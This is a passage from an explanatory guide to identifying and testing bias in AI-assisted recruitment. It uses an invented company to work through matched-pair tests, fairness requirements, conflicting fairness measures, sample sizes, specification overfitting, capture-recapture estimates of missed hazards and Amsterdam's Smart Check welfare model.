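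Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people came up with on their own were more systemic and long-term, while those the assistant suggested mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. Generated scenarios tend to repeat familiar harms. The researchers tried to prevent this by giving the assistant a taxonomy of risks to cover and the ideas already on the team's board. Even so, raters scored the novelty of the chatbot risks at 1.83 out of 3 with the assistant and 1.80 without it.

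Records of real failures are another remedy. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a planned product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents, ranks the most relevant ones and generates scenarios of how something similar might happen again. A language model rated the tool's choice of incidents above a generic method's in 86.2% of comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the researchers trained the ranking on relevance scores that also came from a language model, and the two models' ratings may simply favour the same kinds of incidents. A trial with 21 people is more informative. The original version matched products to incidents on eight features, such as the technology, the industry and the intended users, but none recorded which vulnerable groups a failure had harmed. In response to the participants' comments, the researchers added 13 more features, including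 vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

Real cases may also reach developers who doubt that fairness concerns them. The "sticky stories" of harm in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) are meant for such developers.

Even with these tools, scenarios cover only what a person or model thinks of. A Farsight participant admitted taking a very American point of view and never imagining that a government might use the product to monitor people's phones. The online workers who completed the AHA! stories all came from North America and would know little about, for example, British carers' benefits. Buçinca and colleagues suggest recruiting people who represent those affected to complete the stories, but did not try this. The invented company could pay a dozen people who have returned from career breaks to do so, which would cost less than most software.

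The company should use the tool after that. Most workshop participants wanted to develop their own ideas before they consulted the assistant, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend AHA! mainly as a second check. The company should also leave enough time to question the tool's suggestions. One participant said that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

### Matched pairs

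The harm imagined in a scenario may never happen, so a team can test some scenarios once a working version of the system exists. The test uses matched pairs, which are two applications identical except for one detail. Boufaied and colleagues describe the principle as individual fairness, under which two equally qualified candidates who differ only in gender should have similar chances of selection.

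Suppose the invented company takes 500 past applications and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It submits all 1,000 copies and treats a recommendation from the model as an invitation:

| Invented figures | Woman's version invited | Woman's version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's version invited | 90 | 28 | 118 |
| Man's version rejected | 12 | 370 | 382 |
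| Total | 102 | 398 | 500 |

The system invited 118 of the 500 men's versions (23.6%) and 102 of the women's (20.4%). In 460 pairs it treated both versions alike, so all the evidence of a difference comes from the other 40. If the name made no difference, those 40 should divide roughly evenly, with about 20 favouring each sex. In fact 28 favoured the man and 12 the woman. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how uneven this is:

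(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 256 / 40 = 6.4

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the name probably affected the decisions.

The pairing makes the test sensitive. If the company had compared 500 men with 500 different women and found the same two rates, chance could have produced a gap at least that large about 22% of the time. Differences between the applicants would have obscured the effect of the name.

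A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some pairs of applications may receive different decisions even if the name is irrelevant. The company can measure this variation by submitting pairs of identical applications. If 24 of 500 identical pairs received different decisions, much of the disagreement in the main test would come from this variation, though the variation alone should not favour men. If the company asks a model to choose between two applications, it should also present every pair in both orders, because the order can affect the model's answer.

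Such a test is worth running. *Bias Ahead* (Voria, De Lucia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found bias when language models recruited people using their GitHub profiles, where programmers publicly show their work.

A matched-pair test can still miss a serious bias. Both copies of an application have the same career history, so a model that penalises career breaks penalises both. Suppose again that 40% of women and 10% of men have a gap of more than a year, and that the system rejects everyone with a gap and invites 10% of the rest. Changing the names would make no difference, but the company would invite 6% of women and 9% of men. A system could therefore pass a test on names and be much worse for women than the one in the table.

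Nor does the test show which decisions were right. Of the 28 women's versions that the system rejected while inviting the man's, some may have deserved an interview and some not, and only an independent rating could tell. The result also depends on the applications chosen. If the company had picked 500 borderline cases, where a small change in score can alter the outcome, it would probably have found more disagreement. (The next section covers how large a difference to allow and how many pairs to use.)

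Testing the recruiters takes more planning, because anyone who reads the same application twice under different names will notice. Each recruiter should see only one version of each application, with the versions assigned at random. This compares different people's judgments, so the company needs more applications to detect a difference of the same size.

### Changing one detail and nothing else

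Replacing "Rupert" with "Kayleigh" changes the applicant's apparent class as well as sex. If Kayleigh does worse, either could be the cause. Names can also suggest age, and a name that readers associate with an ethnic minority may make them guess that the applicant was born abroad or speaks English as a second language.

One remedy is to ask people outside the team what they would guess about the owner of each name, and to use only names that differ in the intended respect. The company should use many names for each group, so that one unusual name can't distort the results. It could also make four versions of each application, with names such as Rupert, Arabella, Kyle and Kayleigh, to separate the effect of sex from that of class. The same method works for other combinations, such as sex and age.

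Changing one detail can make an application implausible. If an application mentions maternity leave and the company changes only the name, from a woman's to a man's, it now describes a man who took maternity leave. The model may mark him down because the application looks odd. Deleting the leave from both versions avoids this, but also removes the detail most likely to attract bias. Changing it to "parental leave" in the man's version makes him believable, but then the two versions differ in more than the name. Since no version is right for every purpose, the company could test both a minimal change and a realistic one and compare the results. Before doing so, it could ask readers who don't know which applications were edited to pick out any that seem strange.

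Even the payroll worker's scenario, which relies on copies of applications with and without a gap, is harder to test than it looks. Filling the three years with work would give the copy without the gap three more years of experience. Moving her earlier jobs three years later would keep her experience the same but make her look three years younger. Moving the jobs is probably better if the model doesn't receive her age, but the company would also have to move her graduation date, or she would have the same gap between graduation and her first job.

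The method does not work for some characteristics, such as age. Evaluators cannot change an applicant's age from 30 to 55 and leave everything else the same, because the older applicant must have done something in the extra 25 years. It makes more sense to compare real applicants of different ages whom independent raters judged equally qualified.

### Sensitive prompts as early warnings

Scenarios and pairs both require someone to decide which situations to test. Voria and colleagues propose a way to detect risky situations automatically in systems that use a language model. They define a sensitive prompt as an input that is not discriminatory in itself but whose topic, such as disability, gender roles or national identity, is likely to lead to a biased or harmful answer. A program that recognised such inputs could warn developers before the model answered.

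The researchers collected 12,801 prompts, some from real users and some from ChatGPT, and labelled 2,710 of them sensitive. They gave 500 of the sensitive ones to three small open models, three times each, and judged all 4,500 answers by hand for accuracy and tone. All three models completed "Man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse". Depending on the model, 17% to 21% of the prompts about identity and diversity received no adequate answer in three attempts.

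Voria and colleagues tested no ordinary prompts for comparison, so their experiment can't establish their conclusion that sensitive prompts carry a higher risk of inadequate answers. Inadequacy is also much broader than bias. Prompts about relationships had the worst results, with 37% to 51% receiving no adequate answer. One failed answer explained how to hide an affair without commenting on the deception. Current models would probably do better on many of these prompts.

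The program that recognises sensitive prompts correctly classified about 91% of the prompts in the researchers' own collection. In a set of questions based on South Korean news headlines, it found only 51% of the sensitive ones. A company would therefore have to test the program on its own material before relying on it.

In recruitment, a warning of this kind could easily fail to appear when it is needed, because the prompt "Rate this application from 0 to 100" contains no sensitive topic. If the program scanned the applications instead, it might flag one that mentions a wheelchair and overlook the payroll worker's, which contains only dates. Sending flagged applications to a recruiter for special attention could also make disabled applicants wait longer than everyone else.

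The invented company would do better to use the list of sensitive topics while it is still designing the system. It could take an ordinary application, add one sentence that mentions a disability, a religion or a period of mental illness, and see whether the score changes. Because any extra sentence might change the score, it should also test another copy with an equally long sentence about something neutral, such as a hobby.

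## Writing requirements that can be tested

By now the invented company has pages of notes on what could go wrong, and most of them are still only worries. "The model may penalise career breaks" gives a developer nothing to build and a tester nothing to check. To turn a worry into a fairness requirement, the team has to fill in seven entries:

1. the bias source
2. the group at risk, and whom to compare it with
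3. the measure
4. the tolerance, meaning how much difference the company will accept
5. the data for the check
6. the person responsible
7. what happens if the check fails.

Without the last two, a failed check may produce a report and nothing else.

### Three requirements for the invented company

| | Data | Model | Decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Past recruiters may have undervalued women, and their invitations became the labels | The model may mark down career breaks, which more women have | The standard form may not let some disabled applicants show what they can do |
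| Group | Qualified women, compared with qualified men | Applications with a break of over a year, compared with copies without one | Disabled applicants, though anyone may ask |
| Measure | Share of qualified applicants whom the labels mark as positive | Share of applications that the model recommends | Whether each request for another form of assessment gets a reasoned decision before the vacancy closes |
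| Tolerance | Five percentage points | None beyond chance | No exceptions |
| Data | Independent ratings of a random sample of past applications | 1,600 matched pairs, drawn afresh for each version of the model | The log of requests and replies |
| Responsible | Head of data | Lead developer | Head of recruitment |
| If it fails | Nobody trains a model on those labels | The new version stays out of use | The vacancy stays open for that applicant |

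The requirements on the data and the model each specify a number to test against. The requirement on the decision process needs a procedural check, because a group average can't show whether the form excluded a particular applicant. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, because a complete log could still contain only copied refusals.

The model requirement's tolerance of zero assumes that a manager has already found and recorded that career breaks don't predict job performance.

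### Two decision trees for choosing a measure

The measure is usually the hardest entry to fill in because there are so many to choose from. Baresi and Criscuolo (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software*, sorted the common definitions of fairness into a taxonomy and built a decision tree for choosing among them. Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the tree as six questions leading to 12 measures.

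The first question is whether past knowledge is relevant. Users who answer no get measures that rely on the system's predictions and, if they wish, on legitimate attributes such as qualifications. Users who answer yes choose whether they care about wrong predictions, correct ones or both. If they choose wrong predictions, they decide whether false negatives or false positives matter more and how cautious the decisions should be. If they choose correct predictions, they decide how to balance predictions against past decisions.

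The invented company could easily answer the first question wrongly. Its "past knowledge" is a record of whom its recruiters invited, so answering yes would treat those invitations as the correct decisions. Until it has independent ratings, it should answer no and compare selection rates. Once it has them, it can answer yes, then choose wrong predictions and then negative ones, which leads to the share of qualified applicants who were rejected. That share is 100% minus the true positive rate, so this route supports the company's existing five-point limit on true positive rates.

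Criscuolo and colleagues extended the tree with seven causal measures. One is counterfactual fairness, under which a woman should get the same decision she would have got as a man. To apply it, a team has to assume what else in her life would have been different, and several sets of assumptions may fit the data equally well. Criscuolo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the extended tree in real projects.

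In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) made a simpler tree for their model-auditing software. Data scientists and policymakers they had asked to try the software complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on which to use. The tree's central question is whether the decision helps or hurts the people selected. If it hurts them, as a fine does, the team should compare how often members of each group are wrongly selected. If it helps them, the team should compare how often members of each group are wrongly missed. An interview helps, so the company should again compare how often it rejects qualified applicants from each group.

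In one real case from the same paper, a sensible path through the tree led to a useless measure. A US city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. About 4.4% of those 400,000 would reoffend, or roughly 17,600 people, so even a perfect choice of 150 would miss more than 99% of those who needed help. Saleiro and colleagues therefore rejected the share of reoffenders missed as a measure and instead compared the false omission rate, which is the share of the people left out who went on to reoffend. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and they counted this difference as a bias in the model.

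But with only 150 places, nearly everyone is left out, so the false omission rate is almost identical to the group's overall rate of reoffending, whichever 150 people are chosen. A team can catch this problem by calculating its proposed measure for a hypothetical perfect model and for a terrible one. If the results are nearly the same, the requirement does not test how good the model is.

### Why the measures conflict

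A team might hope to avoid the choice by requiring several measures at once. This often fails when the groups have different base rates, which here means different shares of qualified people. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for one vacancy at the invented company, and that 40 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified. Three possible models each find half of the qualified people in both groups, so the true positive rate is always 50%:

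| Invented figures (women / men) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and invited | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 |
| Unqualified but invited | 6 / 8 | 10 / 5 | 4 / 14 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who are invited) | 10% / 10% | 17% / 6% | 7% / 18% |
| Predictive value (share of the invited who are qualified) | 77% / 56% | 67% / 67% | 83% / 42% |
| Selection rate | 26% / 18% | 30% / 15% | 24% / 24% |

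Each model makes one more measure equal and leaves the other two unequal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. In a group of *N* people, the model invites TPR × *pN* qualified people and FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified ones. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those invited is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of predictive value. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

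FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ on the right side of the equation. It is 40/60 for the women and 20/80 for the men, so the women's false positive rate under Model B has to be 2.67 times the men's.

The same arithmetic explains the dispute over COMPAS. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so no adjustment of the program could have satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica.

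Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores to which no cut-off has been applied. They consider three conditions. In each group, the proportion of people with a given score who are qualified should equal that score, so 70% of those with a score of 0.7 should be qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

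The vacancy shows why. If the scores meet the first condition, each group's scores must add up to its number of qualified people, 40 for the women and 20 for the men. Suppose qualified people average 0.7 in both groups. The 40 qualified women then account for 28 points, leaving 12 for the 60 unqualified women, an average of 0.20. The 20 qualified men account for 14 points, leaving 6 for the 80 unqualified men, an average of 0.075. The two averages could match only if no points were left for unqualified people, which would mean that every qualified person scored 1 and everyone else 0.

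Replacing the model with people does not avoid the conflict, because the theorem applies to human judgments too. In its approximate version, the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. With base rates of 20% and 22%, the conflict would be small enough to stay within most tolerances.

Across all the company's applications, 20% of each sex are qualified, so no conflict is mathematically necessary. But a team that used past invitations to identify who was qualified would find base rates of 8% for women and 10% for men in the first invented year. It might then conclude that some inequality was mathematically unavoidable, even though the company's own recruiters had created the difference in base rates.

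### Who should choose

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend which condition to give up. Someone at the company has to choose between models like A, B and C, and the choice depends on what the company owes to different people. A developer can calculate the consequences of each model but has no special standing to make the choice.

Boufaied and colleagues want the relevant stakeholders to agree on definitions and measures early in a project. Their examples of stakeholders include developers, policymakers, AI experts and lawyers, but not applicants. *What is the Fairness Tree?*, by Cheng, presents an interactive tree from Carnegie Mellon University that is also meant for the people whose lives a tool will affect. Users who can't answer a question follow one branch to the end, then the other, and choose the result they prefer. That seems sensible, since few people have a view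 on false omission rates but many can say which of two outcomes is worse.

Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* usefully has the team work out which groups the system might harm, and how, before using a tree to pick a measure. Participants also need to understand one another. Sethia (2021), in *Multi-Level Fairness Framework*, interviewed nine people working on three models at the Dutch bank ING and concluded that people in each role needed information in terms they could understand. Counts of people, as in the table of three models, would probably work better than the names of measures in a meeting of people in different roles.

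The manager responsible for recruitment should make the final decision after hearing from applicants and the company's lawyer. The record should include the measures the manager rejected and who is worse off as a result. The Alan Turing Institute expects formal measures to be lawful, clearly defined, justifiable and accessible to the people affected, so the company should also publish its choice.

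### Setting the tolerance

The best-known tolerance is the US guideline of 80% for selection rates, known as the four-fifths rule. The invented company just met it in its first year, although qualified women fared worse than qualified men. Software that applies the rule to other measures, as Aequitas can, accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The results for that year would be:

| Invented figures | Women | Men | Ratio | Result | Difference |
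|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 8% | 10% | 0.80 | Pass | 2 points |
| True positive rate | 35% | 45% | 0.78 | Fail | 10 points |
| Share of qualified applicants missed | 65% | 55% | 1.18 | Pass | 10 points |

The last two rows describe the same fact, yet one fails and the other passes. A company could pass just by reporting the people it missed instead of the people it found. The difference is ten percentage points either way, which is a good reason to write the tolerance as a difference.

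The four-fifths rule also does not account for the number of people involved. With 10,000 applications, invitation rates of 8% and 10% pass the rule, even though chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time, so the gap is almost certainly real. A company that gave every applicant the same 10% chance could still fail the rule, because it would invite fewer than 8% of the 200 applicants with a declared disability about one year in seven.

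The rule may not last in its present form either. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a plan to rescind the guidelines behind the rule to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The Civil Rights Act would still prohibit selection methods that create unjustified barriers for a group. A ratio of selection rates can't show whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, which is the question under that law according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* by Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission.

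It is better to set a tolerance by counting people. With 600 qualified women a year, a five-point gap means 30 women miss an interview they would have had at the men's rate. The company can ask applicants and managers whether 30 is acceptable, and what it would take to reduce the number to 15. Without that discussion, five points is just a convention. Criscuolo and colleagues give 5% as the typical threshold for one measure of discrimination against individuals, but a common threshold may be wrong for this company.

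### How many people a check needs

A tolerance is only useful if the company can tell when it has exceeded it. To detect a difference between two true positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of qualified people it needs in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a company with no real gap would get a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the check would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. For rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385.

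| Rates to tell apart | Qualified people per group | Women's applications to rate | Time to receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | About 1,900 | About 8 months |
| 50% and 45% | About 1,560 | About 7,800 | 2.6 years |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The raters have to assess five applications to find each qualified person, because nobody knows in advance who is qualified. The company receives more applications from men, which helps a little, but even if it rated all 10,000 of a year's applications, it would detect a true five-point gap only about 54% of the time.

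The five-point limit looks precise but is hard to check. Raising it to ten points would make the check feasible within a year, but would mean accepting that 60 qualified women a year may miss out. Combining three years of ratings would provide 1,800 qualified women, enough to check the five-point limit, but the company may well have replaced the model by then.

Checking in two steps is probably the best compromise. Each year, raters would assess about 1,900 applications from each sex, which would take about 190 hours at three minutes per application. They would stop if the measured gap were five points or less, and otherwise rate the rest of the year's applications before anyone decided what to do. The first step would flag a true ten-point gap about 92% of the time, and a company with no gap would have to go on to the second step about one year in six.

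The requirement must also specify who has the burden of proof. In the first invented year, with every application rated, the measured gap of ten points has a 95% margin of error of nearly five points, so the true gap is probably above five. But a measured gap of seven points could reflect a true gap anywhere from about two to 12. The company would then pass if critics had to prove that the gap exceeds five points, but fail if it had to prove that the gap is smaller. The burden should fall on the company, because applicants bear the harm and have no say in how many applications the company rates.

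For the 40 qualified applicants with a declared disability, the margin of error on their true positive rate alone is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.155

or about 15 points either way. A measured rate of 45% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 30% to 60%. Even five years of records would leave a margin of seven points. This is why the requirement for this group concerns how the company handles requests.

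Matched pairs need no raters, so the company can test far more of them. With a tolerance of zero, it only has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. It then needs roughly 7.84 × *d*/*g*² pairs, where *d* is the share of pairs that receive different decisions and *g* is the difference between the two recommendation rates. In the earlier test on names, *d* was 8%. If it is the same here, detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,570 pairs, which the requirement rounds up to 1,600. The requirement has to fix this number in advance, because a developer could otherwise pass by testing only 50 pairs and failing to detect a difference.

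### Specifications that software can check

Ramadan and colleagues propose using software to help write and then check fairness requirements. Their plan starts with two linked knowledge graphs, which are maps of concepts and relations that a program can read. One would hold general knowledge about fairness and the law, and the other knowledge about a field such as lending. A tool would use them to help an engineer fill the gaps in a template. At the invented company, the result might be this requirement, with the filled gaps in italics: "Among *qualified applicants*, the *invitation rates* of *women* and *men* must differ by no more than *five percentage points* in *each year*."

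Software would then turn the completed template into a machine-readable rule, attach it to the design diagrams and carry it into the code. Tests based on the rule would run automatically whenever a developer changed the code.

The most attractive part of the plan is checking a design before anyone has trained a model. In one of the paper's examples, a loan system sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, a reviewer can see from the diagram alone that the system may treat younger and older people differently. In another example, a bank uses nationality in its money-laundering checks, where the law permits it, and passes the resulting risk score to the model that sets credit limits. Someone who reviewed only the credit model would see the risk score but might not realise that it carried information about nationality.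 A program could trace every such path and repeat the check after each change.

Ramadan and colleagues offer a roadmap and report no working framework or trial. An earlier tool, MBFair, can verify software designs, but only those made of if-then rules and only for individual fairness. Any such tool also needs people to supply facts, such as that income is a proxy for age among a particular bank's customers. Software could check the invented company's requirement on the model unaided. For the requirement on data, it could do the arithmetic after people had rated the applications. For the requirement on the decision process, it could confirm that every request received a reply, but not that the reply was reasonable.

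### Meeting the target without its purpose

The main objection to formal targets is that people will meet them in ways that defeat their purpose. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defines specification overfitting as an excessive focus on specified measures at the expense of the broader goal or of the system's performance. The invented company, which invited 35% of qualified women and 45% of qualified men, could easily do this. If it invited 70 fewer qualified men the next year, their rate would fall to 40% and the company would meet its five-point limit without making any woman better off.

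Roth's team surveyed 74 AI papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured some property besides success at the main task, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, the researchers tried to improve that measure, and 48 of the papers examined how the attempt affected other measures. But 59 of the 74 offered no recommendation on how developers should use the measure. These counts do not measure how often systems overfit in practice.

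Regulation could make overfitting more tempting. Under the EU AI Act, systems that comply with official technical standards are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act rests on two unstated assumptions: that some measure accurately captures each requirement, and that changing a system to pass will not make it worse overall. The company that turned away 70 qualified men is a counterexample to both assumptions.

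A defender of formal requirements can reply that the company could add the missing condition by requiring that neither group's true positive rate fall below the previous year's. The precise rule at least made the loophole visible, whereas a vague promise to treat women fairly would be even easier to meet without doing anything, and nobody could prove a breach.

The critics can answer that someone has to notice each loophole first, and that every new condition is another target that can be met unfairly. With both conditions in place, the company could still raise the overall rate for women by inviting more younger women while rejecting more women over 45.

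That answer is a good argument against relying on a formal target alone, but a poor one for having no target. The company can make overfitting harder by withholding some measures from the developers. For example, an auditor could calculate the rate for women over 45 without telling the developers beforehand which subgroup the audit would cover. Drawing new matched pairs for each version of the model also helps, since developers who see the same 1,600 pairs every time will eventually tune the model to them.

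Each requirement should also include a sentence stating its purpose, such as "so that a qualified woman has the same chance of an interview as a qualified man". When a check passes, someone outside the development team should confirm in writing whether the company achieved that purpose, and should have the authority to record a failure if it did not.

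## Judging whether enough has been found

The invented company's requirements cover only the bias sources that somebody found. Nobody can count the sources that everyone missed, so no method can prove that the list is complete. An academic in one of the focus groups on Fairness Hazard Analysis asked Broccia and colleagues, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?"

The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really identify discrimination once it has occurred. That seems too pessimistic about some sources of bias, since a matched-pair test can expose a bias before launch. But she is right about sources that depend on how people will use the system, because nobody has used it before launch.

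An outside reviewer can still judge whether the team searched well enough that it would probably have found a serious omission.

### What a reviewer can check

The reviewer can take each source on the list and look for the requirement that deals with it. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to trace fairness requirements through the whole life of a system, and a simple table is enough to start. Where a source has no requirement, the table should give the reason and name whoever accepted it. Part of the invented company's table might look like this:

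| Bias source | Requirement, or reason for none | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Past recruiters may have undervalued women | The labels must mark qualified women and men as positive at rates within five points of each other | Who made the labels |
| Recruiters may follow the score without thinking | The software hides the score until the recruiter has rated the application | The design of the screen |
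| Advertisements may not reach some groups | None. Outside the scope, accepted by the head of recruitment for one year | Where the company advertises |
| Skin tone may affect a rating | None. Nobody sees applicants before the interview | Applications staying in writing |

The reviewer should also trace each requirement back to its source of bias. A requirement without one may be left over from an earlier design, or may address a problem that somebody knew about but never wrote down.

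Traces break easily. In Broccia and colleagues' paper, a table that groups the proposed controls by type includes a control for a fifteenth hazard at the university school, which had only 14. Most of the school's numbers in that table make sense only if someone removed the fourth hazard after drawing up the table. This is probably a harmless editing slip, but in a company's files, a reviewer would want to know what the missing hazard was and why it disappeared.

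A perfect trace shows only that the team dealt with what it found. To judge the search, the reviewer can ask for the separate lists that analysts made before they compared notes. In the two recruitment cases, both analysts found 13 of the 29 hazards, and each of the other 16 was found by only one of them, so either analyst working alone would have missed many. They discussed those 16 and kept them all, perhaps because all were sound, or perhaps because colleagues are reluctant to reject each other's findings.

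People who know the process can then say whether each hazard is realistic and what the list left out, but they need enough time to do so. The manufacturer's director thought that nothing important was missing, but her feedback session covered 15 hazards and their controls in 30 minutes, about two minutes for each pair. The school's two staff members had two hours for 14 hazards, and they pointed out the informal cases that the diagram had missed. A reviewer's judgment that nothing is missing is therefore weak evidence if the review was rushed, and even weaker if the reviewer is responsible for the process.

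### Estimating how many are missing

Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

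For hazards, the first analyst's list plays the part of the marked fish. Write *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number of hazards each analyst found, *m* for the number they both found, and *N* for the unknown total. If the first analyst found the same share of the second analyst's hazards as of all hazards, then *m*/*n*₂ = *n*₁/*N*, which gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Broccia and colleagues published the overlap between their analysts but did not make this estimate, so the calculation here is an addition to their study:

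| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Found by one analyst | 9 | 9 |
| Found by the other | 13 | 11 |
| Found by both | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards listed | 15 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 9 × 13 / 7 ≈ 16.7 | 9 × 11 / 6 = 16.5 |

About two hazards seem to be missing at the manufacturer and two or three at the school. These estimates are very uncertain. Even if the method's assumptions held, the usual margin of error would range from no missing hazards to about five at the manufacturer and six at the school. The estimates also depend on what counts as the same hazard. If the analysts had treated one of the seven shared hazards at the manufacturer as two different ones, the estimated total would be 19.5, with 16 listed, and the number missing would double to about 3.5.

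The formula assumes that the set of hazards stays the same while both analysts look, that every hazard is equally easy to find, and that one analyst finding a hazard doesn't make the other more likely to find it. It also assumes that every entry is a real hazard. The first assumption is reasonable when both analysts have the same diagram. The second and third are unreasonable, because some hazards are obvious to everyone and others will be missed by anyone using the same method.

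Suppose a process has 30 hazards, 12 of which neither analyst can see because the diagram leaves them out. Each analyst finds 12 of the other 18, with eight in common. The estimate is 12 × 12 / 8 = 18, and the analysts have listed 16, so only two seem to be missing when 14 actually are. Something similar probably happened at the school. Both analysts worked from the same diagram, and one had led the development of the method while the other knew it well. No amount of overlap between their lists could have revealed the informal cases.

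The estimate can also be too high. If one analyst examined mainly the application form and the other mainly the interviews, each might find eight hazards, with only one in common, and the formula would give 64. The formula is therefore unsuitable when analysts divide the work between them.

### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have studied this method for decades as a way to decide whether a document needs another inspection. The most relevant test is in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues. They used requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected individually. The number of defects in each document was known, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the actual number. For example, a 17-page specification for a cash machine contained 29 defects.

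The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend that teams of four or more use a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The estimates for the two recruitment processes each used two analysts and the simplest formula, so they fall well short of that recommendation.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates, because software work does not fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience, but a team new to fairness would not have that experience. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used more realistic material: requirements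 documents from a student project that people went on to build from. But Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the first decade of research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and concluded that the field still needed experience of applying the method.

An older technique does not need a second analyst. Someone plants a few known defects and uses the share that the inspector finds to estimate how many real ones the inspector missed. Briand and colleagues report the objection that planted defects are usually much easier to find than natural ones. Planted fairness hazards would probably also be easier to find, since whoever plants them must already know about them.

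These results support treating the estimate as a good reason to keep looking when it is well above the number listed, but not as a reason to stop when it is close to that number. The invented company could have four people, including a recruiter and someone with a disability who has applied for jobs, separately examine the whole process and list what they find. If the fourth list adds nothing that would change a requirement, the company can reasonably move on to building the system.

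### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what this kind of work requires and still built a biased system. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describe what they found.

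The city decided in advance that it wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It also chose a fairness measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice of measure affects which group appears worse treated. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, but among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.6% against 33.3%).

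The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, objected. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, so consulting affected people has changed a design in at least one real case. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

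The city then ran the model on a year of recent applications and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The caseworkers' decisions were biased the other way, against women and Dutch nationals. The developers corrected only for nationality, by reweighting the cases in the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

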